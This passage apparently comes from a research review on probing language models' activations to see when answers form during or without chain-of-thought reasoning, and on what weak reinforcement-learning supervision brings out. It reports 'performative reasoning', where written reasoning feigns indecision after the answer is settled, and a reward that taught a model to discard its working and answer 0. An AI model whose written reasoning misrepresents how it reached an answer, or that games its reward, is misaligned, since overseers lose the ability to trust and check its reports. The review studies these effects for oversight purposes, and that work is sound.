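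GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to about an hour. The researchers also measured a question's difficulty by the smallest number of tokens that an older reasoning model, o3-mini, needed to solve it. On that scale GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens. The horizon in minutes doubled every 373 days, with a confidence interval from 167 to 691 days, and leaving out any single model barely changed the trend.

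The benchmarks include some factual questions, so the result partly measures recall. Human time is also an imperfect measure of how much a model has to calculate. A chemistry question that takes a student ten minutes may take a model one lookup if it has read many similar questions. The researchers think the headline figure tracks reasoning well but imperfectly. The figure may also be too low, because models trained to reason may perform below their ability when a prompt forces them to answer at once.

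Progress has been faster with written reasoning. The evaluation group METR found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubled every 182 days. That rate gives a sixteenfold increase over two years, compared with fourfold for doubling every 373 days. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of task. Redwood Research thinks the gap is growing because most gains since GPT-4 have come from reasoning that models write out.

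### Filler tokens and repeated questions in mathematics

Meaningless extra text helps models with calculations as well as with recalling single facts. The researcher who measured the chains of real facts had earlier tested this on fairly easy competition math problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them when answering immediately. It solved 51% when the problem was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, and did equally well when the prompt instead repeated the problem several times. In sums such as uranium's atomic number plus Euler's age at death, five repeats raised the same model's accuracy from 65% to 85% when the prompt contained no worked examples.

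As with recall, the extra tokens let the model do more work in parallel but don't add layers. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, it could compute 40 × 80, 40 × 6, 7 × 80 and 7 × 6 at different tokens and add the results in a later layer. Repeating the question also helps because a transformer reads from left to right, so it can use the whole first copy when processing the details in the second.

Li and colleagues mention an early experiment in which adding a row of dots before the answer worked no better than answering directly. The models in it were older, and later models seem to have learned to use the extra space, though only to a limited extent. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-link questions from 46% to 60%, but didn't enable it to answer four-link questions.

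### A jump in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better than Redwood Research's trend predicted. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon without chain of thought between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics problems alone. Redwood's trend had pointed to about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

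The estimate is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and fitting a curve requires some failures. A curve fitted to the unmodified short-answer benchmarks gives 2.5 hours. The researchers judged this too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly perfected gave 9 minutes instead.

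Individual benchmark scores don't depend on these choices. Without a chain of thought, Astra solved 77% of the competition mathematics problems, against 39% for GPT-5.5, and 78% of the chess puzzles, against 34%. It followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error. Counting to 500 as filler after the problem raised its competition mathematics score by 12 percentage points. But Astra solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, a similar number puzzle. In both, a solver usually has to settle one square before working out the next.

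A change in design may explain part of the jump. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning it runs some of its layers more than once in a single pass. OpenAI has not released the design, but its chief scientist said that Astra's calculation depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that Astra's depth is still two or three times that of OpenAI's best previous models.

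Running the same layers again could do more than add depth. If an ordinary transformer works out the middle term in layer 20, it can no longer use a fact stored in layer 10. A looped transformer returns to layer 10 with the middle term already worked out. This would remove the ordering problem that Balesni and colleagues described, though nobody outside OpenAI can check whether Astra works this way.

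A design could also go much further by passing activations, instead of written tokens, from one step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an idea of the scale. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text and revises it over many rounds. If the intermediate drafts count as readable, its depth is at most 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. If they don't, the bound is 608,016, or almost 29 times the ordinary model's depth. These figures use a slightly different count from that of Sheffield and colleagues.

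Improvement can come from training as well as depth. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their pretraining makes them better at predicting text. A better-trained model can do more with the same number of layers, for instance by recalling in one step something that a weaker model has to calculate in three.

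### What a one-pass probe can reach

A model that answers immediately does all its work in the pass that reads the end of the question, and a probe reads the activations from that same pass. The no-CoT horizon is therefore a rough guide to the answers a probe could find there, though probes sometimes detect correct answers that a model wouldn't give. In mathematics, a supervisor would probably do better to add filler after the question and read the activations at the end of the filler.

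This is good news for the supervisor, within limits. A probe fitted to GPT-6 Astra could plausibly pick up verdicts that a probe fitted to GPT-4 would not have found, on competition problems that no one had answered in writing.

But 50% accuracy is a low standard for a judgment that nobody can check. If the supervisor wants 80%, Astra's horizon falls from about 19 minutes to about a minute and a half, on the same assumptions. The probe also gives a score even if the model didn't finish its calculation. Mallen and colleagues could tell which kinds of arithmetic their probes failed on because they had the right answers. With questions that people can't answer, a supervisor would have no direct way to see which calculations the model had too few layers to finish.

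The horizon that probes find for a single pass has grown more slowly over the long run than the horizon models reach by writing. Astra is an exception, since its one-pass horizon rose to roughly six times GPT-5.5's within months, far faster than METR's trend. If that gain came from running layers twice, it may be a one-time jump, and later models could return to yearly doubling. Developers could also add more loops, and the one-pass horizon would then keep rising quickly. Even so, a pass of fixed depth would fall short on questions that need more dependent steps than it has room for, as checking a long proof may.

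## When does the answer appear while a model is reasoning?

The depth of a single pass limits what a probe can find at the end of a question. A reasoning model then writes hundreds or thousands of tokens. To find out when the answer appears, researchers stop the model at different points in its chain of thought and try to recover the final answer from what it has done so far. If this works before the model has written anything, the model either had the answer stored or worked it out while reading the question. If it works only late in the chain, the written reasoning probably produced the answer.

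### Three ways to look for the answer early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers in two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, using only multiple-choice questions with four options.

One method is forced answering. Researchers cut off the chain of thought at some point, add the end-of-thinking marker and the start of an answer, and read the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D.

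Another method is to use a monitor, a second language model that reads the chain of thought up to the same point and predicts which option the first model will choose. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash and told it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet favor any option.

A linear probe that read R1's activations one token at a time recovered the model's final choice only 32% of the time, averaged over the whole chain of thought, when chance was about 28%. An attention probe reached 88%. It predicts from a learned weighted average of the activations at all tokens so far, so it can pick out the few tokens where the answer shows. R1 apparently doesn't keep its current answer readable at every token, and a supervisor who probed only the latest token would have wrongly concluded that the activations didn't contain the answer.

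An attention probe trained on random labels stayed at 28% accuracy. This control doesn't rule out that a probe solves the questions by itself, but a probe this small could hardly answer university exam questions.

### Three things a probe can predict

Suppose the right answer to a question is B. Halfway through its chain of thought, the model has tentatively settled on A, but it will end up choosing C. Researchers have fitted probes to predict the right answer, the model's current answer, and its final answer, and these three are easy to confuse.

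| Probe | What it predicts | Where the labels come from | Correct output here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome probe | The answer the model will end up giving | The model's own final answers | C |
| Truth probe | The right answer | An answer key | B |
| Verification probe | Whether the answer the model has just reached is right | An answer key | No |

Boppana and colleagues used outcome probes, which are fitted to labels that come from the model's own answers. A supervisor could therefore fit one on questions that nobody can answer, but it would only predict what the model will say, including its mistakes. Truth probes and verification probes need known answers, so for superhuman judgments a supervisor would have to fit them on easier questions and hope that they also work on the harder ones.

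### Recall questions and hard questions

The researchers used two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux has exam questions in 57 subjects, which mostly test recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps to answer. They fitted the probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA.

On MMLU, both the probe and forced answering predicted the models' final choices accurately from the start of the chain. The best probes did clearly better than chance while R1 was still reading the question. The monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Until then, the models wrote as if they were undecided, although they would already have given their final answer if stopped. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

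To measure the difference, they split each chain into 20 equal parts and compared how fast each method's accuracy rose. The figures below are the average gaps between these rates. A value near 0 means the monitor's accuracy rose about as fast as that of the probe or forced answering.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
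| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS. This may be partly a measurement problem, because its reasoning chains have fewer steps and the probe transferred badly, averaging 51% on its GPQA answers compared with 68% on R1's. GPT-OSS may also reach its answer early on some hard questions.

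When the answer appears also depends on the model's size. The researchers repeated the MMLU test on smaller models trained on R1's reasoning. Averaged over the chain, the best probe recovered the final answer 55% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 32 billion and 88% in R1 itself. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain. A small model may therefore have to work out an exam question that a large model can answer at once.

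On a question about what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90% throughout. On another question, about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe's confidence in the answer that is right for Python 2 rose to 90%. At the 38th step, R1's reasoning took into account the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to the right answer.

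Changes of mind in the text seem to be mostly genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization less than half as often per step in those responses as in the rest. But these moments didn't reliably come just before or after a shift in the probe's output, and the pattern varied with the model and the questions.

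Stopping R1 and taking the probe's answer once the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens, though the paper's headline saving for GPQA is lower, at 30%. R1 often seems to have its answer well before it stops writing, even on hard questions.

An early answer isn't necessarily stored, because a large model can do work in a single pass that would take a person several minutes. On MMLU, though, most questions need only a fact, so early answers are more likely to be stored. The multiple-choice format also makes early answers more common, because a model can often recognise a fact that it couldn't produce.

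### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* whether an early answer also influences what the model writes next. They tested five small models, trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, on four kinds of yes/no question. One kind asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier using an iPhone at Iwo Jima.

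The outcome probe uses the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no", taken at the last token before the reasoning began. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was about 0.99 or higher on anachronisms and questions about acceptable behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports questions, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles about the order of objects. Written reasoning helped most on the logic puzzles, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, for example, from 65% to 90%.

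Pushing the model toward the opposite answer, by adding the probe's direction to its activations while it wrote, flipped more answers than an equally strong push in a random direction. In one case the model was judging whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible. After the push, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct, but the model drew a conclusion that didn't follow from it.

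The researchers kept up the push while the model wrote its final answer, so they acknowledge that they may have biased the choice directly instead of changing an earlier decision. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 pairs of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need their reasoning. But the early answers could still change. Replacing the reasoning with misleading reasoning changed between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms, even though the probes could read answers on that task almost perfectly before any reasoning.

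In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probe was considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and the push had almost no more effect than a push in a random direction. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models determine their answers largely within the chain of thought, which would make sense if reinforcement learning has taught them to rely on it.

Whether a small model uses its reasoning also varies by model and task. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) changed one step of a correct chain of reasoning, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer shrank. On arithmetic word problems, Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek coding model lost more than 96% of that preference. On a set of logic problems that Gemma 2 9B answered with 99% accuracy, the same change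 strengthened its preference for the right answer.

### The sentence where an answer settles

Boppana and colleagues could track only four answer options. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, extended forced answering to problems with open answers, such as competition mathematics. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer, and checked whether the answer matched the one it gave after its full reasoning. They left out problems that the model got right without reasoning and those where reasoning raised its confidence only a little. The remaining answers are therefore close to what this report calls computed answers.

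These answers usually appeared suddenly. In GPT-OSS 20B, the model's confidence at most sentences was near either its level without reasoning or its final level. The largest jump after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary. It often came after 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 and 43–68% in GPT-OSS 20B.

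Before the boundary, the models were often confident in a different answer that they later dropped. When GPT-OSS 20B attempted the same mathematics problem several times, it tended to make the same wrong guesses along the way. Reasoning chains with such guesses were more than twice as long as chains that went straight to the final answer.

After the boundary, the models often kept hedging and rechecking, with little effect on the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this by changing some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. When they changed half the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 72% of runs for changes after the boundary and 27% for changes before it.

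The comparison is a little unfair, because the "before" condition also removed the rest of the chain, so the model had no chance to correct the error. Corrupting the later text also changes 28% of the answers, so that text has some effect. Scalena and colleagues add that it may have uses their test can't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the questions, which seems to conflict with the contrast between MMLU and GPQA. Some of the disagreement is probably because they excluded questions that models could answer without reasoning. The easy MMLU questions stood out because R1 could answer so many of them that way.

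Some answers appear only at the end of the reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict the final answer from the activations at each token of a model's reasoning, on 12 kinds of task. In one task, the model worked through a list one digit at a time to decide whether a certain digit occurred an even or odd number of times. The networks' accuracy stayed around 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. When the question was whether two points lie on the same loop, accuracy stayed at chance until the model had traced a complete path. On simpler tasks, the networks found a rough early signal of the answer, which the researchers attribute to pattern matching.

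Their networks, like the linear probes that failed on R1, read one token at a time, so they could have missed the answer. But the answer was probably absent here, because the models also did little better than chance on these tasks when they had to answer without reasoning.

The late answers in the counting task are compatible with the earlier ones in competition mathematics. A model that counts digits one by one has the result only when the list ends, while one that solves an equation halfway through its reasoning and spends the rest checking it has the result much sooner. In both cases, the reasoning produces an answer that a readout at the start would have missed.

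### Moving a reasoning state into a direct answer

If the activations in a chain of thought contain the answer, it might be possible to transplant them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tests this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The researchers recorded the activations at every token of a chain. They then asked the same question, told the model to answer immediately, and replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt with one of the recorded sets. About 17% of the recorded sets led Llama to the right answer, and 28% led Qwen to it.

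For each question, they then combined the sets that worked, subtracted part of the average of those that didn't, and turned the model's activations in the resulting direction. Across 25 tasks, Llama's accuracy rose from 46% when answering directly to 85%, compared with 69% with a full chain of thought. Qwen's rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77%. The models wrote about 19 tokens per question, a tenth of the usual length.

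These numbers should be discounted heavily because the researchers used the correct answer to each question to decide which activations to combine into a direction for that question. A chain supplies around 200 sets of activations, and on a question with two or three options, some of them will push the model to the right option by chance and be selected. A single direction averaged over all the questions in a task did no better than the ordinary direct prompt, and the researchers also failed to predict each question's direction from the prompt. A supervisor who doesn't know the answer therefore can't yet find the direction.

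After the transplant, the models wrote 39 to 66 tokens of brief working on arithmetic problems before giving an answer. So the transplanted activations seem to have started a calculation, and they may not have contained its result.

### Does the model know when it is right?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, fitted verification probes to predict whether the answer a model has reached is correct. They split long chains of thought wherever the model changed course with words like "wait" or "alternatively", and used another model to extract the answer from each piece and check it against the answer key. The probe was trained to predict whether that answer was correct from the activations at the end of the piece. In many cases a linear probe was enough.

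The probes worked fairly well on the kind of problem they were fitted on. AUROC was generally above 0.7 and exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The probes' scores were also mostly well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers scored at 0.8, for example, were right. Stopping the reasoning at the first answer that a probe scored above 0.85 cut token use by 24% and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%.

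Probes worked less well on harder problems. A probe fitted to an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of school competition problems, had an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH and 0.76 on the harder AIME problems. Its average calibration error grew from 3 to 28 percentage points. About a third of the model's intermediate answers on AIME were right, compared with three quarters on MATH, so the probe had probably learned to expect too many correct answers. Its AUROC on logic puzzles was 0.63, but even a probe fitted on those puzzles reached only 0.67. A supervisor who fits a probe on problems people can check and then uses it on harder ones could get a usable ranking of answers but badly misleading probabilities.

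Zhang and colleagues also found that the probe could predict to some extent whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing it. Halfway through a piece of reasoning, its accuracy was 10 percentage points below its peak of 79%. This is hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers were correct, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would have done about as well as the best one.

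The paper's title is about knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues also use the probe's score to measure the model's confidence. Knowledge and confidence would be the same thing only if the model were never confidently wrong. A high score could mean that the model has checked the answer and found no mistake, that it has settled on an answer whether or not it is right, or that the problem is easy. All three would produce a high AUROC on problems that the model usually gets right when it is confident.

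The savings from stopping early don't show that the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones. A probe that recognised only easy problems would also let the model stop early on those and continue on the others, and it would beat a rule that always stops after the same number of attempts. A better test would compare right and wrong answers to the same problem, especially wrong answers that the model doesn't go on to revise. Until someone runs that test, it seems safer to treat the probe's score as a measure of the model's confidence, which often but not always matches whether the answer is right. The difference between confidence and correctness matters a great deal for superhuman judgments, because nobody could catch the confident mistakes in any other way.

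### The answer about to be written

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) objects to research that reads decisions from activations. A model that weighs several candidate answers names them as it goes. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain whatever produces that name. A probe at that point might therefore detect the next candidate to be mentioned, and researchers could mistake this for the model's decision.

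To separate the two, Han and colleagues had models solve artificial puzzles with several candidate answers, all presented in the same way so that surface features didn't reveal the right one. The models wrote out their reasoning as ordinary text, with any special thinking mode turned off. The researchers kept only runs that ended in the right answer. In each, they found the first place where the model was about to name a wrong candidate before it had named the right one, and took the activations at the token just before the name. They trained two probes of the same design on these activations, one to predict the candidate about to be named and the other to predict the final answer.

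| Model and task | Next candidate named (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, artificial puzzles | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, artificial puzzles | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logic puzzles | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) |

For Qwen3.5-4B on the artificial puzzles, the probe's accuracy was 73 percentage points above chance for the next candidate but only 3.5 points above chance for the final answer. Chance is higher for the next candidate because that candidate is always wrong, which leaves one fewer possibility. The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, and it fell to 39% two tokens after.

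A probe can also fail because it isn't sensitive enough. To check for this, Han and colleagues added a trace of the right answer to the activations for the artificial puzzles, and the probe detected it even at a tenth of the full strength. The model could still represent its final answer in a form that the probe couldn't read.

They also replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random place in the same text. The final answer almost never changed. This fits the idea that the candidate the model names next is separate from its decision, but the researchers treat the result as exploratory. They draw no conclusion about cause from an earlier attempt to steer the models with the probe, because it failed its own basic check.

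The most interesting part of the paper is a counterexample that the researchers found themselves. They tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MMLU questions, with an attention probe that could read the whole chain of thought so far. At points where the next option mentioned differed from the model's final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 points, while the probe for the next mention beat its baseline by only 23. The final-answer probe was already 40 points above its baseline before the model had referred to any option by its letter.

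Qwen3.5-4B seemed to show the same reversal on MMLU, although this analysis was unplanned. Han and colleagues can't say why the order changed, because the questions, the probe and the positions all changed together. They tried to vary these separately, but couldn't complete the comparison because their probes for the next mention didn't train properly on the artificial puzzles. One plausible reason is that the final answer to many MMLU questions is available from the start, while the models had to work out the answers to the puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance on the puzzles when it had to answer directly, and the probe detected no sign of the answer in Qwen3.5-4B's activations at the end of the prompt.

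The MMLU experiment also shows that an outcome probe tracks the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the right answer 12% of the time. A supervisor who relied on it for the right answer would have been misled on 88% of these questions.

### Which earlier results survive

The main MMLU result from Boppana and colleagues holds up against the objection. The probe already works at the very start of a chain, when the model is not about to write the letter of an option, so an imminent mention can't explain the result. Forced answering gave the same result without any probe. The "New World Order" example also counts against the objection, because the probe stayed on one option while the model discussed all four. Han and colleagues themselves consider the early-answer results compatible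 with theirs.

R1 may still change an answer that the probe can already read. In the Python example, it abandoned an answer that the probe had rated at 90%, and the small models in the study by Cox and colleagues often gave up early answers when they read misleading reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that reason in activations instead of words, finding that "early readability does not imply irreversible commitment". It is therefore safer to say that a model would give this answer if stopped now than to say that it has decided.

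The commitment boundary holds up for a similar reason, because Scalena and colleagues located it with forced answers. But forcing an answer pushes the model to commit to one it might have gone on to question, and recording only the most likely answer at each point hides smaller shifts in probability. The probes that Scalena and colleagues trained to detect the boundary haven't been tested with the control that Han and colleagues recommend, which is to fit a second probe for the next mention at the same tokens.

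For answers that appear only at the end of a chain, the objection changes how to interpret the final jump. When a model has just counted the last digit, it is also about to write "even" or "odd", so the experiment by Xu and colleagues can't distinguish having the answer from being about to write it. The objection doesn't affect their finding that the answer was unreadable earlier, and the puzzles of Han and colleagues show the same pattern.

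The objection mostly doesn't apply to the verification probes, because knowing which number a model is about to write doesn't tell you whether the number is right. It is still unclear whether Zhang and colleagues' probes detect correct answers or only confident ones.

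## Does weak supervision of a reasoning model bring out answers or ways of working?

A few labels might pick out a way of working out an answer, such as the remainder test for prime numbers, even though they can't pick out an answer that the model hasn't worked out yet. A supervisor who gets the model to run the test gets a new answer without teaching the model anything.

A stored method here means a procedure in the model's parameters that it can apply to new questions once something triggers it. The students that Burns and colleagues trained had little chance to show one, because they gave their verdicts in a single pass. A reasoning model writes at length before it answers, and rewarding correct final answers affects all of that writing. If training on a handful of answers improves its results on hundreds of other problems, most of the improvement must come from what the model already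 held, because so few answers don't contain enough information to explain it.

### Eight problems

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning on small open models. The model writes eight attempts at a problem, each with its chain of thought. A program compares each final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0, without grading the reasoning. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

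In the most extreme version, the whole training set was eight problems. Rahman and colleagues drew them, at different levels of difficulty, from problems that the model had solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. They then measured how long the model kept improving on them:

saturation step = the first update t at which r(t) ≥ 0.99 × r_max

Here r(t) is the average reward at update t, and r_max is the highest average reward in the run. From the saturation step on, the model's average reward on its training problems is close to r_max. The table shows this step for several models and how many percentage points each had gained by then on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems.

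| Model | Subject of the eight problems | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph puzzles | 150 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 55 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Science | 61 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Graph puzzles | 29 | 9.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose pretraining included an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, gained 29.7 points from training on eight math problems. The rest of that run added at most 1.5 points. Another run, trained on 2,048 problems, was 2 points behind at the update where the first run had gained its 29.7 points, so the other 2,040 answers had not helped by then.

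The graph puzzles are better evidence of a stored method. After training on eight of them, such as finding the largest island on a grid, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 21 points higher on mathematics. The answers to those puzzles are no use on MATH-500, so the training must have changed how the model works.

Some of that change may be superficial, because part of the gain could come from learning to finish a solution and state the answer clearly. Yue, Chen and colleagues observed in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that base models, which have had pretraining but no further training, often write unformatted or nonsensical replies when the prompt contains no examples. The supervision also amounted to more than eight answers. Rahman and colleagues needed the answers to many more problems to find eight of suitable difficulty, and by update 302 the program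 had graded about 155,000 attempts at those eight.

### Wrong answer keys, and no key at all

Rahman and colleagues then went back to 2,048 problems and corrupted the answer key. They chose a share of the problems and replaced the right answer to each one with the wrong answer the model gave most often. The Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science even when 70% of the key was wrong. This is probably because the right entries all reward sound reasoning while each wrong entry rewards a different mistake, so training reinforces only sound reasoning across problems.

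Llama's results got worse once half the answer key was wrong. On mathematics, its training reward stayed almost the same however many answers the researchers had corrupted, so it fit wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

They also tried two rewards that need no answer key. Majority voting samples 16 answers and treats the most common one as correct. It helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on mathematics and science. The other rewards the model for being confident in its next token, and it eventually ruined every model they tried.

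A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model shows how majority voting goes wrong. After the model had received 846 updates on science problems, the researchers asked it how to prepare a sugar solution of a certain strength with 100 grams of water. It correctly worked out that this took 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also worked out the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its attempts agreed on 0, so they all earned the full reward. The reward had taught the model to ignore the result of its working, although it could still do the working.

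### Models with no method to start

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between Qwen and Llama to pretraining. Qwen saturated faster on the graph puzzles, which are rare in training text, and was also less robust to wrong answers on them. They conclude that a long climb before saturation predicts improvement on new problems.

That rule is only rough. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated at update 170, much earlier than the mathematical version, but it gained more on MATH-500 (at least 32 points) and on three of four sets of science questions.

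They also asked another model to judge whether each chain of thought supported its final answer. On mathematics, Llama's correct answers followed from its reasoning much less often than Qwen's, which suggests that Llama had memorised the eight answers. Llama's attempts were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain its failure.

To give Llama what it lacked, the researchers then fine-tuned copies of the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, one with full written reasoning and another with only the final solutions. They repeated this with a version that had first been trained on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text. They then trained all the models with the same weakly supervised reinforcement learning.

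Only the copies trained on written reasoning learned much from eight problems or from majority voting. The copy that had both the reasoning and the extra text did best in every setting, including when 70% of the answer key was wrong. Written reasoning without the extra text brought modest gains from eight problems and from majority voting, but almost none with the corrupted key. Combining the extra text with final solutions alone helped only a little, and only with the corrupted key.

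For Llama, then, the weak signal worked only after strong supervision. The researchers had verified the final answers in all 43,500 reasoning examples, so this stage taught the model how to work rather than prompting it to do something it already did well. To do the same for judgments beyond human ability, a supervisor would need examples of good reasoning about them.

### Added ability or better odds

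Even when reinforcement learning works, it may not give a model any new ability. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them at k in the tens or hundreds on mathematics, code and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

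The researchers tried to rule out lucky guesses. The base model solved 25 of the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, at least once but in less than 5% of its attempts. They read its solutions to these problems and, for 24 of the 25, found at least one with sound reasoning. Results were similar in coding, where luck is even less likely to explain a correct answer because a program has to pass many tests.

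They also measured how surprising the trained model's solutions were to the base model, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p_t )

where T is the number of tokens in the solution and p_t is the probability that the base model gave to token t. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the base model was certain of every token. The trained model's solutions scored as low as the solutions that the base model was itself most inclined to write. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contained these ways of reasoning and that training only made them more frequent. This test covered just two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

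Rahman and colleagues reply that in their experiments pass@k rose at every k they tried, up to 16. But their figures partly support Yue and colleagues. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on eight problems, the gain on MATH-500 was 29.7 points for one attempt, 12.3 for four, 6.2 for eight and 2.6 for 16. Most of the problems it learned to solve reliably were therefore ones it could already solve in 16 tries. On the much harder AIME competition of 2024, the gain grew with k, from 7.3 points for one attempt to 16.7 for 16, which is five of the competition's 30 problems. But 16 attempts is a small sample, and the model might have solved those five before training if given 256.

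A better explanation of the limit comes from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The usual algorithm scores each attempt by comparing its reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every score is 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of reinforcement learning can strengthen a method the model uses occasionally, but it cannot reward one the model never uses.

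Cai and colleagues therefore looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They wrote worked solutions for 20 of these with a stronger model's help, trained the original model on these solutions, and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than in the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning alone had lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised pass@k at every k.

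The dispute is partly about what counts as something the model could already do. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a model has some chance of producing any text if it makes enough attempts. Whether a problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts is within its ability therefore depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

The evidence is also limited to fairly small models and short training. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given much more reinforcement learning would overtake its base model, and Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

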